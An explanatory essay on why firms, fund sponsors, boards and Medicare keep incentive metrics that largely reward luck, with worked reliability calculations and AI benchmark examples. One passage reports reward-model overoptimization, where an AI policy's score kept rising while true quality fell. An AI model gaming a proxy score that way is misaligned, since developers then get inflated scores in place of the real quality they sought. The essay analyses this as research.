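# Why institutions keep incentive metrics after evidence shows they reward noise

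## What it means for a metric to reward noise

Many firms, health systems and research fields keep paying, ranking or promoting people by a number after someone has shown that the number mostly reflects chance. A few ideas from the statistics of testing help state this puzzle precisely.

An incentive metric is a number that an organisation uses to decide pay, penalties, rank, hiring, publication or promotion. A fund manager's annual return is an incentive metric if the firm uses it to set the manager's bonus. An AI model's score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models) is also an incentive metric if a laboratory promotes the researchers who raise it.

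Noise is the random part of a score, which would change if someone measured the same performance again. A surgeon whose skill never changes will still lose more patients in some years than in others. Nobody can rerun a surgeon's year to see how much of the difference was luck, but a tester can ask an AI model the same question a hundred times. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses this repetition to separate two sources of noise. A language model's answers to the same question vary, and its score also depends on which questions the testers happened to pick. The choice of questions matters even for a model that always answers the same way. Suppose one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. Each model's number of correct answers has a standard deviation of 5, so a fresh set of 100 questions could easily reverse the order.

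### Reliability

Whether a given amount of noise is a problem depends on how much the people being scored really differ. Reliability puts the two together in a number from 0 to 1:

reliability = signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Signal variance is the spread of people's true levels of performance, and noise variance is the spread that chance adds. Reliability is signal variance divided by the sum of the two. It ranges from 0, where every difference between scores is luck, to 1, where every difference is real. John Adams explains the ratio in *The Reliability of Provider Profiling* (2009), a tutorial on scoring individual doctors written for RAND, a US research organisation.

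A metric's reliability depends on the group it is used to measure. Adams gives the example of a quality check with a 95% pass rate across all doctors. With enough patients, an analyst can measure each doctor's pass rate very precisely and still be unable to tell the doctors apart, because their rates hardly differ. The same check's reliability may differ between a whole country and a single city, and it can fall as the weaker doctors catch up. A metric that was worth using when an organisation adopted it may therefore stop being worth using, even if data collection stays the same.

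Nobody can observe true levels directly, so analysts usually estimate reliability by scoring the same people in two periods and correlating the results. If skill stays constant and each year brings fresh noise of the same size, the two sets of scores share only skill, so their covariance equals the signal variance. Dividing that covariance by the total variance of the scores gives the correlation, which is the same ratio as in the formula above. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman (2011) explains in *Don't Blink! The Hazards of Confidence* that if luck alone separates investors, their ranking changes randomly every year and the year-to-year correlation is zero.

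The correlation can misstate a metric's reliability. It comes out too high if luck carries over, as when an investor holds the same lucky stock for both years. If people's skill changes between the two years, the correlation comes out too low, so RAND's tutorial treats such retests as giving a lower bound. A manager defending a metric with a low correlation can therefore argue that people's skill changed. That may be true, but it does little to justify using the metric for promotions, which depend on how someone will perform later.

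### A worked example

If a firm's annual performance score has a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 9, its reliability is 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1. The units don't matter because reliability depends only on the ratio of the two variances.

If scores have a correlation of 0.1 from one year to the next, the best forecast for an employee who finishes this year 20 points above the average is 2 points above it next year (0.1 times 20). This is called regression to the mean. People with extreme scores tend to land closer to the average the next time because extreme scores are partly due to luck that will not repeat. Likewise, the best forecast for a colleague who finished 20 points below the average is 2 points below. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, the higher scorer has only about a 56% chance of beating the lower scorer next year, so promoting one and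 dismissing the other is little better than choosing at random.

The multiplier is the reliability, and it appears wherever people select on a noisy score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) has the same equation for reward models, programs that score an AI model's answers during training. These scores stand in for the quality the developers want.

Averaging over several years helps, because luck tends to cancel while skill accumulates. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of *n* periods, where *r* is the reliability of one period:

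reliability of the average = *n* × *r* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

With *r* at 0.1 and eight years of scores, this is 0.8 / 1.7, or about 0.47. Dividing the noise variance of 9 by eight and putting the result into the original ratio gives the same answer.

Adams cites a rule of thumb from the psychology of testing that conclusions about individuals need a reliability of about 0.9 and conclusions about groups need 0.7 to 0.8, so 0.47 is too low for either. He also calculated how often a bonus scheme that rewarded everyone with a score in the top quarter would pick the wrong people. The table shows some of his error rates beside the number of years that the firm in the example would have to average.

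| Reliability | Years of averaging needed | True top quarter who miss the reward | Everyone else who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 | 60.9% | 20.1% |
| 0.50 | 9 | 39.0% | 13.1% |
| 0.70 | 21 | 28.9% | 9.8% |
| 0.90 | 81 | 16.3% | 5.5% |

People's skill changes over 81 years, so collecting more years of data will not make a metric this noisy fit for judging individuals. The metric in the top row is still better than a lottery, since it misses 61% of the true top quarter and a lottery would miss 75%. A score with a reliability of 0.1 carries some information, so it may be sensible to give it a small weight instead of none.

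Averaging also removes only the noise that changes from one measurement to the next. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applied the same kind of ratio to 22 benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and turns its output into actions. Reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994, depending on the benchmark, for ranking pairings of model and scaffold. For ranking the models alone, it ranged from 0.148 to 0.841, because some models do well with one scaffold and badly with another. Most of the benchmarks whose designs the paper lists had results from only two scaffolds. Adding tasks without limit would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097, because more tasks don't make up for having too few scaffolds. A leaderboard, or public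 ranking of models, can therefore help a customer choose a complete system and still be a poor basis for crediting the team that trained the model.

### Noise, systematic error and gaming

Critics often call a metric "noisy" when its error is systematic, meaning that it pushes scores the same way each time. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes systematic error in a set of 500 programming tasks, where a model passes a task if its code passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI took 138 tasks that one of its models had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six engineers review each one. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of them. Some tests demanded a function name that the task description never mentioned. Sixty-four runs average out most of the luck in a model's answers,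 but they don't remove the effect of these faults. OpenAI also found that every leading model it checked could reproduce the original fix or details of the task text for certain tasks, which means that the models had been trained on some of the answers.

Reliability does not detect this kind of fault, because the formula counts any lasting difference as signal, including a lasting difference in who has seen the answers. A metric can therefore be highly reliable while measuring the wrong thing. RAND's tutorial makes the same point about doctors. If a measure of care mostly reflects whether patients take their medicine, a doctor with a stable group of careful patients will score well year after year.

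Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes noise from gaming, in which people raise the score without improving the performance it stands for. In its scheme, anyone who selects the highest scores also selects lucky ones, even if everybody is honest and the metric has no bias. Gaming also requires a person with different goals who responds to the metric. Researchers can also tell the two apart in data. Under the simple equation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, noise makes a high score overstate true quality, but a higher score still predicts higher true quality. In that paper's experiments, true quality fell while the score kept rising, so simple noise could not be the whole explanation.

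Real cases mix these faults, especially in AI. Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard that ranks models by the votes of users who compare two anonymous answers. For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, a gap due entirely to noise, and four other models ranked between them. Some companies could use this noise to game the leaderboard by testing many versions privately and publishing only the best, because the highest of several noisy scores is higher on average than a single score. SWE-bench Verified had noise as well as broken tests. Under a rule of thumb that Wang derives from comparisons of many pairs of models, two models scoring around 80% on its 500 tasks need to differ by about 3.5 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

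The word "noise" is sometimes used for systematic error. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark the company had recommended. It estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, through overly strict tests, missing instructions and similar defects. These are systematic errors, despite the title. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. More measurement reduces noise but doesn't remove bias, and gaming calls for changes in the rules, such as a ban on withdrawing bad results.

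### When continued use counts as persistence

Persistence here means that an organisation goes on using a metric for the same stakes after evidence of its unreliability has reached the people who decide on it. A case has to show four things:

- The metric had stakes attached, such as pay, penalties or selection.
- Someone produced evidence that it was unreliable.
- That evidence reached the people with the power to change the metric.
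- They went on using it for the same purpose afterwards.

Stories about bad metrics often establish only the first two conditions. Kahneman's account of his national service in the Israeli army shows how the test works. He helped grade candidates for officer training by watching groups of soldiers carry a log over a wall, and the grades decided who was eligible. Every few months the assessors compared their grades with the later judgements of commanders at the training school. Their forecasts were barely better than guesses, but they kept grading new candidates in the same way. The account establishes the stakes and the continued use, but Kahneman does not say whether the officers who could have abolished the exercise knew of the failure, as the assessors did. The poor forecasts also do not prove that the grades were noisy, since a consistent grade would predict just as badly if carrying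 logs had little to do with being an officer. His better-known story is about a firm that paid bonuses for investment results with no year-to-year consistency. It does not fully establish the fourth condition, because Kahneman is inferring when he says he is "quite sure" that the firm carried on as before.

An organisation that keeps a metric may also leave it unchanged or revise it. OpenAI revised one in 2024, when engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) suggests other changes, such as dropping the noisiest parts of a benchmark. Or the organisation may keep the metric for information but stop attaching consequences to it, for instance by showing doctors their own scores privately but no longer basing their pay on them.

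Keeping a metric unchanged is the only clear case of persistence. An institution that removes the stakes has stopped persisting, even if it still reports the number. If it modifies the metric instead, whether it has persisted depends on whether the change fixes the fault. For example, if an agent benchmark is unreliable because it tests too few scaffolds, adding tasks leaves it about as unreliable as before, and an organisation that makes only that change has still persisted.

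Researchers and critics have proposed four main causes of persistence:

- On the identity explanation, people reject or ignore the evidence because accepting it would undo their view of themselves as skilled.
- On the sunk-cost explanation, they keep the metric because they have invested in it or would have to admit a past mistake.
- On the coordination explanation, each user keeps the metric because the others use it, even if all of them privately doubt it.
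- On the self-interest explanation, those who score well, or whom the metric shields from blame, have power over whether it stays.

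## Records from finance: bonuses, fund hiring and executive pay

Finance has some of the longest records of noisy incentive metrics. Advisers, fund managers and chief executives get a new score every year, so researchers can check whether the same people keep scoring well.

### Kahneman's adviser firm

While preparing a talk for a firm that gave financial advice to very wealthy clients, Kahneman asked for data and received the investment results of about 25 anonymous advisers for eight consecutive years. An adviser's results for the year mainly determined that year's bonus. Kahneman ranked the advisers in each year and correlated the rankings for every pair of years. The 28 correlations averaged 0.01.

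The evening before the talk, Kahneman and the economist Richard Thaler had dinner with the executives who set the bonuses and asked them to guess the correlation. The executives expected a low number, but none expected zero. Kahneman and Thaler told them that the firm was rewarding luck as if it were skill, at least in building portfolios. Kahneman saw no sign that they disbelieved this, and the dinner went on calmly. The advisers reacted just as blandly the next morning. One executive, driving Kahneman to the airport, told him a little defensively that nobody could take away what he had done for the firm.

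An average of 0.01 looks like proof that the advisers had no skill, but 25 people are too few to prove that. The precision of the average follows in four steps:

1. If skill plays no part, the correlation between two rankings of 25 people has a variance of 1/24, or a standard deviation of about 0.20. A single pair of years therefore reveals very little.
2. Without skill, the 28 correlations are also uncorrelated with one another, so averaging them divides the variance by 28. The standard error of the average is the square root of 1/(24 × 28), or about 0.04.
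3. Two standard errors on either side of 0.01 give a range from about −0.07 to 0.09. The data therefore cannot exclude a yearly reliability of 0.08.
4. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a yearly reliability of 0.08 becomes (8 × 0.08) / (1 + 7 × 0.08) over eight years. This is 0.64 / 1.56, or about 0.41.

The standard error in the second step would be somewhat larger if the advisers differed in skill, so values a little above 0.08 are possible too. The full eight-year record may have contained real information about which advisers were better.

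But the firm based each bonus on a single year's results. At a reliability of 0.08, noise makes up 92% of the variance in a year's scores. Kahneman was therefore right that the bonuses mostly rewarded luck, even though his data don't show whether the advisers had some skill.

### How funds set their managers' bonuses

Performance bonuses like those at Kahneman's firm were also common among US mutual funds, which pool money from many investors. Since 2005, US regulators have required these funds to disclose how they pay the people who choose their investments. Ma, Tang and Gomez (2018), in *Portfolio Manager Compensation in the U.S. Mutual Fund Industry*, collected the disclosures of more than 4,500 funds from 2006 to 2011. Almost all of the funds paid a variable bonus, and 79% explicitly tied it to investment performance. Among funds that gave figures, about 70% allowed a bonus at least as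 big as the manager's base salary, and 35% allowed more than twice the salary.

Most of these funds were more careful than Kahneman's firm about the period over which they measured performance, which ranged from three months to ten years and averaged three years. A yearly reliability of 0.08 would rise to about 0.21 over three years, but most of the variance would still be noise.

Ma and colleagues found little evidence that funds with performance bonuses later earned better returns than other funds, after allowing for differences between the funds, their managers and their parent firms. They take this as a sign that each firm picks the contract that suits it. Performance bonuses were more common where the manager had no large stake in the firm and so had less reason to share its interests. Such a bonus could be worth paying for the effort it encourages, even if it often goes to the wrong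 person.

### Whether high-ranking funds stay on top

A performance bonus picks out good managers only if high returns reflect something that lasts. The usual test is to choose funds that did well and track the whole group's later performance, including funds that close. Cochrane and Moskowitz, in *Luck versus Skill*, call Mark Carhart's 1997 study of one-year and five-year records a modern classic of this method. By their summary, it found that past performance is essentially no guide to future performance.

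S&P Dow Jones Indices runs a simpler test every year. It has a commercial interest in the result because it licenses the indices that many low-cost funds copy. The latest edition, *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025* by Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues, ranked actively managed US funds by their returns and counted how many stayed near the top in every following year. The table compares some of its results for share funds with what luck alone would produce. Large-cap funds buy shares in the biggest companies.

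| Starting group | Followed until | Share that stayed every year | Expected from luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarter of large-cap funds, 2023 | 2025 | 28.9% | 6.25% |
| Top half of large-cap funds, 2023 | 2025 | 49.4% | 25% |
| Top quarter of all share funds, 2021 | 2025 | 0% | 0.4% |
| Top half of large-cap funds, 2021 | 2025 | 4.5% | 6.25% |
| Top half of all share funds, 2021 | 2025 | 7.9% | 6.25% |

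Over five years, the results are close to what luck would produce. By luck alone, only about two of the 505 funds in the third row would have stayed in the top quarter, so the zero there is less damning than it looks.

Over three years, far more funds stayed on top than chance alone would produce, but this doesn't necessarily mean their managers were skilled. Funds in the same category often follow similar styles, so a market trend can raise the returns of the same funds for several years and then lower them together. This seems to have happened to funds that buy shares in small companies. Of those in the top quarter for 2015 to 2020, 58% fell to the bottom quarter for 2020 to 2025, and fewer than 3% stayed in the top quarter. If luck in the two periods had been independent, they would have spread about evenly across the four quarters. If a trend caused this, it was luck for the managers,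 but a three-year bonus window would not have averaged it out.

Ganti and colleagues also compare the two five-year periods for all US share funds. They say 50% of the top-half funds should stay in the top half by chance, but only 30% did. However, that 30% counts every fund that closed, merged or changed its style as a failure. Among the top-half funds that still had a ranking in the second period, 47% were in the top half again (30.24 / (30.24 + 33.95)), close to the 50% expected by chance.

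Top funds in some categories were more likely to stay on top. Among 38 top-quarter funds that bought high-yield bonds, which are loans to riskier borrowers, 47% were in the top quarter again five years later. In S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Europe Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025*, 16% of top-half share funds stayed in the top half for five years running, compared with the 6% expected from luck. Past returns are therefore a poor guide to future returns in most categories, though in some they reflect more than chance.

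### Why returns may not last even if skill does

All of these tests assume that a skilled manager would keep earning high returns. Berk and Green (2004) argue in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* that this assumption is wrong. In their model, some managers are better than others, but each manager's good ideas can absorb only so much money. When a fund does well, investors add money, and its returns fall until they do no better there than in an index fund.

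A simplified example shows how this hides skill. Suppose one manager can find $10 million of extra profit a year and another can find $2 million, and both charge a 1% fee. Investors add money to the first fund until it reaches $1 billion, when the extra profit just covers the fee. The second fund reaches that point at $200 million. Both funds now earn the same percentage return, although the first manager finds five times as much profit. In this model, a correlation of returns near zero does not show that managers have equal skill. Berk and Green fitted the model to data on money flows and fund survival in a 2002 working paper, and found the data consistent with about 80% of managers having enough skill to earn back their fees.

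Berk and van Binsbergen (2015), in *Measuring skill in the mutual fund industry*, measured skill in dollars by multiplying each fund's abnormal return, before fees, by the amount of money in the fund. The Investment Adviser Association's *Measuring Active Managers' Value Added* (2019) puts their sample at over 6,000 funds between 1975 and 2011. The average fund added about $3.2 million a year. Differences between funds on this measure lasted up to ten years, and funds that earned more in fees tended to perform better later.

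Economists still dispute this picture. Cochrane and Moskowitz describe a study in which Eugene Fama and Kenneth French simulated how many funds would have outstanding records if no manager had any skill. After fees, the actual number of outstanding funds was essentially no higher than luck would produce. The average fund also trailed the index after fees, whereas investors in Berk and Green's model break even. Berk and van Binsbergen reply that this comparison ignores trading costs and judges funds against strategies that investors in the 1970s did not know about. Farnsworth (2025) argues in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)* that the original model mishandles what happens when gains and losses move a fund away from its best size, and proposes an alternative in which investors gradually learn whether a manager is skilled.

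In Berk and Green's model, an unexpectedly good year is real evidence of skill, which is why investors respond to it. If the model is broadly right, unstable returns do not prove that bonuses reward only luck. But firms would still have little reason to keep ranking managers by percentage return. Once money has flowed to the better managers, differences in their returns are mostly luck, and a bonus based on dollars of value added would track skill more closely. Only 19.6% of the funds studied by Ma and colleagues reported that fund size affected the bonus, although about half linked bonuses to the parent firm's profits.

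The objection probably matters less for Kahneman's advisers. It would apply if clients had moved their money to successful advisers until those advisers had too much to invest well, but Kahneman doesn't report that this happened.

### How pension sponsors choose investment firms

Past returns also influence which investment firms get hired. A plan sponsor is an organisation, such as an employer or a state, that runs a pension fund or similar pool of money and usually hires outside firms to invest it. In *The Selection and Termination of Investment Management Firms by Plan Sponsors*, Goyal and Wahal (2008) followed 3,400 sponsors from 1994 to 2003. The sponsors tended to hire firms that had just beaten their benchmarks by a wide margin, and on average the firms stopped beating them after being hired. This is regression to the mean, which is strong when a score has low reliability. In LeCompte's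 summary of a 2006 draft of the paper, newly hired managers of US shares had beaten their benchmarks by 12.0% before being hired and beat them by 0.7% afterwards.

Goyal and Wahal also looked at sponsors that replaced one firm with another. The new firms had better records, but the sponsors' returns would have been no different if they had kept the firms they fired. Sponsors also fired firms for reasons other than poor returns, so some changes may have been sensible anyway.

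In *Choosing Investment Managers*, Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz (2024) studied 5,245 hiring decisions that US sponsors made between 2002 and 2017. For each decision, they compared the chosen firm with others that offered the same kind of investment in the same year. An average candidate had about a 1% chance of being chosen. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of past performance raised that chance by about 29%, or roughly from 1% to 1.3%. Personal connections between the firm and the sponsor raised it by 18%, and strong connections by 69%.

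Over the next three years, the chosen firms earned 0.93% less in total than the firms the sponsors could have picked instead. Public pension systems accounted for the whole shortfall. Their choices fell behind by 1.17%, while other sponsors' choices did about as well as the alternatives. Berk and Green's model can explain why the other sponsors gained nothing from picking past winners, since money flows would already have removed any advantage, but not why public systems did worse than the alternatives. Sponsors may also get something besides returns from a firm with a strong record, such as protection from blame if the investment fails.

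### Executive pay for luck

Company boards often tie a chief executive's pay to profits or the share price, which also depend on events that no executive controls. Economists call this "pay for luck". Boards can often see this kind of luck and remove its effect on pay, which they can't do with most noise. If rising oil prices lift every oil company's shares by 20%, a board can pay its chief executive only for gains beyond 20%.

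In their 2001 paper *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck? The Ones Without Principals Are*, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan showed that many boards do not adjust executives' pay for luck. Shivakumar's *Are CEOs rewarded for luck?* recounts their finding that pay rose with oil prices and with the returns of the executive's whole industry. Bertrand and Mullainathan linked pay for luck to firms without principals, meaning owners who keep watch on the executive.

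Daniel, Li and Naveen (2020), in *Symmetry in Pay for Luck*, re-tested the idea with data on US chief executives from 1992 to 2014. They estimated how much of each firm's return came from its industry and the wider market, and counted that part as luck. They counted the rest as skill, although it also includes luck that affects only one firm. At a firm with typical risk, one extra percentage point of return from luck raised annual pay by $13,056. The same calculation for the part they called skill gives about $16,600. Boards therefore paid about 80% as much for a gain that came from the industry or market as for one specific to the firm.

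Researchers disagree more about whether bad luck lowers executives' pay as much as good luck raises it. A 2006 study by Gerald Garvey and Todd Milbourn found that it lowered pay by less, and many economists took this as a sign that executives control their own pay. Daniel and colleagues reproduced the finding, but it disappeared in data from 2002 to 2014 and after small changes to the method. After trying more than 200 versions of the analysis, they concluded that good and bad luck affect pay by equal amounts. They found no imbalance at poorly governed firms either. These results do not contradict Bertrand and Mullainathan, who asked whether and how much firms pay for luck.

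Symmetrical pay for luck also has defences. When an industry booms, a firm may have to pay its executives more to keep rivals from hiring them away. Executives may also deserve some credit for positioning the firm to benefit from the boom.

Shivakumar, Martina Andreani and Atif Ellahie looked for a windfall that neither defence could explain. A 2017 US law cut the corporate tax rate from 35% to 21%, which also changed the value of taxes that firms had postponed from earlier years. For example, a firm that had set aside $350,000 for a future tax bill might now need only $210,000 and could record a $140,000 gain. Other firms had to record losses. These gains and losses came from past business and had no effect on future profits.

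Among 2,081 firms, chief executives at the firms with the largest gains got a pay rise 8.3 percentage points bigger than chief executives at the firms with the smallest gains, worth around $330,000. Executives whose firms recorded losses were not penalized. The rewards were concentrated at firms with weak boards or little attention from analysts, long-term investors and the press. This is good evidence of pay for luck at poorly monitored firms, though it comes from a single unusual event.

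Other evidence on governance points the opposite way. *Relative Performance Evaluation, Pay-for-Luck, and Double-Dipping in CEO Compensation (Digest Summary)* (Danis, 2015) describes a study in which firms compared executives with their peers when this raised executives' pay, and paid them for luck when that raised it. The pattern was stronger at firms with strong governance. *Globalization and Executive Compensation* (Keller and Olney, 2017) found that exports raised executives' pay even when the increase in exports was unrelated to their talent or actions, and that the effect was asymmetric. The evidence that boards pay for luck is therefore much firmer than the evidence about which boards do it.

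Executive pay appears more closely tied to performance when both are measured over a longer period. *Long-Term Pay for Performance* added up each executive's pay and results over their whole time in the job, and found a link 2 to 10 times as strong as in earlier studies. But luck can still affect who gets the next job. Researchers at SDA Bocconi, a business school in Milan, found that executives of lucky companies were more likely to move to new firms and earned more than their new peers, while performance dropped substantially at the firms that hired them.

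### Which cases count as persistence

Each of these cases meets some of the four conditions for persistence, but none has a complete record.

| Case | Stakes | Evidence that the metric is unreliable | Evidence reached the people who decide | Same use afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahneman's adviser firm | Bonuses | Strong for single years | Yes, in person | Kahneman inferred it |
| Fund managers' bonuses | Bonuses | Strong for future returns, disputed for skill | Probable, but not documented firm by firm | Yes, across the industry |
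| Pension sponsors | Investment contracts | Strong | Probable, but not documented sponsor by sponsor | Yes, across the industry |
| Executive pay | Salaries and bonuses | Strong, but boards may have reasons to pay for luck | Not documented | Yes, across many firms |

Kahneman's case is the only one in which the people who set the bonuses certainly heard the evidence about their own metric. But he reports no further contact with the firm, so it could have changed its bonus formula afterward without his knowing.

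The other cases have the opposite gap. The bonus contracts that Ma and colleagues studied date from at least nine years after Carhart's study, when the evidence on fund returns was already well known in the industry, but they do not show whether a given firm had checked its own managers' scores. CFA Institute's *Daniel Kahneman* (2011) brought the story of the adviser firm to investment professionals, but Ma and colleagues' data end that year, so they cannot show how firms responded.

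Pension sponsors, as a group, come closest to keeping a metric after evidence against it. Goyal and colleagues recall that in 1992 the economists Josef Lakonishok, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny criticised how sponsors delegate investment and predicted that the industry would have to change. Sponsors still favoured firms with high past returns in data that run to 2017, nine years after Goyal and Wahal published their results. Most sponsors also hire consultants to help them search for firms, and those consultants probably know the research. However, the 2024 study pools decisions from before and after 2008, so its main figures do not show whether sponsors gave past returns less weight after Goyal and Wahal's paper appeared.

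Executive pay is the hardest case to classify. A board that pays executives for industry-wide gains may have overlooked the luck in its metric, or it may have decided to match what rival firms would offer. Only the first would be a mistake, and researchers cannot tell from pay data alone which one happened.

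## Records from medicine: penalties and ratings for hospitals and doctors

Medicare, the US public insurer for people aged 65 and over, often cannot change its incentive metrics as freely as a finance firm can change its bonus formula, because Congress wrote several of the metrics into law. Medicare also holds billing records for millions of patients, so researchers can estimate how often chance would have changed whether a hospital was penalised.

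### How the readmission penalty works

A readmission is an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. Since October 2012, federal law has required Medicare to pay less to hospitals with too many readmissions. *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, a web page from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, lists the six conditions and operations that count: heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, chronic lung disease, coronary bypass surgery, and hip or knee replacement.

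HFMA's *FY 2027 IPPS LTCH PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026), written for hospital finance managers, sets out the calculation. It has three main steps:

1. For each condition, CMS divides the hospital's predicted readmissions by the number expected at an average hospital with similar patients. A result of 1.05 means 5% too many.
2. CMS compares this ratio with the median for a peer group of hospitals that treat a similar share of poor patients.
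3. CMS adds up what it paid for the excess readmissions and divides that by its payments for all the hospital's patients. The result is the penalty, up to a maximum of 3%.

Suppose Medicare's base payments to a hospital total $100 million, including $10 million for heart failure. If the hospital's heart failure ratio is 10 percentage points above its peers' median and its other ratios add no penalty, the excess is $1 million, so the penalty is about 1%. The cut applies to base payments for all of the hospital's traditional Medicare patients, not only those with heart failure.

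Medicare penalised 2,304 hospitals (78%) for readmissions in fiscal 2026 and 2,334 (80%) in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, according to Pifer Parduhn's *Medicare penalizes more hospitals for readmissions* (2026). Large penalties are rarer. According to preliminary figures in Advisory Board's *Charted* (2025), 240 hospitals stood to lose 1% or more in fiscal 2026.

### How much of the penalty is luck

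A hospital's readmission rate varies a good deal by chance. If 600 patients each have a 20% risk of returning, the hospital should expect 120 readmissions, with a standard deviation of about 10. A count from 100 to 140 would be unremarkable, so the rate could be 17% or 23% with no change in the quality of care.

Wilcock, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Luck of the draw*, measured how much this matters for the penalties. They took 3,130 hospitals and the 4.2 million discharges between July 2010 and June 2013 that counted towards the fiscal 2015 penalties. Then they created 1,000 hypothetical versions of that fiscal year:

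1. They estimated each patient's risk of readmission from the patient's characteristics and the hospital's own record.
2. For each hospital, they drew a new set of patients at random from its actual patients. Some patients appeared twice and others not at all.
3. For each patient drawn, they picked a random number between 0 and 1. If it was below the patient's risk, the patient counted as readmitted.
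4. They recalculated every hospital's penalty from the simulated readmissions.

Quality of care was the same in every simulated year. Yet a hospital that was not penalised in 2015 received a penalty in 23% of those years, and a hospital that was penalised in 2015 avoided one in 21%. The new penalties averaged 0.57% of Medicare payments, and the avoided ones averaged 0.43%.

The paper gives two figures for how much a typical hospital's penalty varied. The average standard deviation is 0.54 percentage points in the results table but 0.89 in the text. The table's figure is the one to use because it fits the rest of the paper. In a regression of the standard deviation on hospital characteristics, even the type of hospital most exposed to luck has a predicted value of only about 0.75, so the average cannot be 0.89.

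Wilcock and colleagues also found that the variance of penalties within hospitals was 82% of the variance between hospitals, which they describe as a mixture of luck and real differences. This allows a rough estimate of reliability. If luck accounts for 82% of the variance between hospitals, the reliability is 0.18. If that variance is entirely real, the reliability is 1 / (1 + 0.82), or 0.55. Both values are below the 0.7 minimum that psychologists who study testing recommend even for conclusions about groups.

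The simulation has limits. The researchers lacked some of the medical history that Medicare uses, so they reconstructed the 2015 penalties, and their version had a 0.81 correlation with the real penalties. They also estimated each hospital's risk from its record without adjusting for chance. A hospital with three unlucky years therefore counts as bad in every simulated year, which probably makes penalties look more stable than they are.

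Nearly all the luck came from which patients happened to be readmitted after going home. When the researchers kept each hospital's actual patients and redrew only the readmissions, the results barely changed. Luck mattered less at large hospitals because their rates are averaged over more patients.

### What Medicare has changed

Critics had long objected that the penalty punished hospitals for serving poor areas, where patients are more likely to be readmitted whatever the hospital does. Congress responded with the peer groups, which CMS has used since fiscal 2019. Wilcock and colleagues expect luck to still play a role under peer grouping, since chance differences in who was admitted explained so little of that role. Comparing a hospital with more similar hospitals addresses a systematic error but does not make its own readmission count less random.

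A later change does reduce noise. From fiscal 2027, CMS also counts patients in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that now cover more than half of Medicare's beneficiaries. In CMS's *Hospital Quality Program Updates in the FY 2026 Inpatient Prospective Payment System Final Rule* (2025), the official in charge of the programme said this doubles the number of patients. But CMS also shortened the measurement period from three years to two so that the scores would reflect more recent care. Together, the two changes increase the number of patients by about a third.

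The Spearman-Brown formula shows roughly what this achieves, if the new patients are as informative about a hospital as the old ones:

| Data used | Reliability, low estimate | Reliability, high estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Three years, traditional Medicare only (old rule) | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Two years, with Medicare Advantage (new rule) | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| Three years, with Medicare Advantage (not adopted) | 0.31 | 0.71 |

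CMS therefore gave up more than half of the possible gain to get fresher data. Wilcock and colleagues had suggested a longer measurement period, more conditions, or smaller penalties where a hospital's rate is uncertain. CMS is adding one condition, sepsis, which will count towards penalties from fiscal 2030. HFMA reports an estimate that the addition will raise Medicare's total savings from the penalties by about $170 million.

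### The penalty for hospital-acquired conditions

A second programme penalises hospitals for harm that patients suffer during their stay, such as infections and surgical injuries. CMS combines several measures into one score, and the worst-scoring quarter of hospitals lose 1% of their Medicare payments. That quarter is penalised even if every hospital has improved or the differences between them are tiny.

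CMS revised the scoring formula repeatedly in the programme's early years. To test how much those revisions mattered, Vsevolozhskaya, Manz and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement matters*, scored a single set of performance data for 1,704 hospitals in 14 states with each of the formulas for fiscal 2015 to 2018. Each formula penalised 426 hospitals.

| Formulas compared | Penalised hospitals in common |
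|---|---|
| 2015 and 2016 | 95% |
| 2016 and 2017 | 40% |
| 2017 and 2018 | 46% |
| All four | 15% |

The paper gives the last figure as 15% of hospitals, but it must be 15% of those penalised, or about 64. Only 169 hospitals, less than 10% of the full sample, were penalised under both the 2016 and 2017 formulas.

Most of the movement came from new weights in one part of the score, an index of surgical and other complications. Accidental punctures and cuts made up 38% of the index under the 2017 formula and less than 1% under the 2018 one. The old weights mainly reflected how common a complication was, while the new ones also reflected how much harm it did. The correction was sensible, but many hospitals that had paid a penalty under the old weights would have avoided it under the new ones.

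The ranking depends heavily on choices about which reasonable people differ. This instability is not noise in the strict sense, because the performance data never changed. The formulas still agreed more often than they would by chance, since two random selections of a quarter of hospitals would have only 25% in common. The study may also overstate the problem, because about 60% of the penalised hospitals in its sample had no infection data, so their scores depended entirely on the index whose weights kept changing.

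CMS made no changes to the programme in its rule for fiscal 2027. It expected to penalise 721 of 2,891 hospitals.

### Scoring individual doctors

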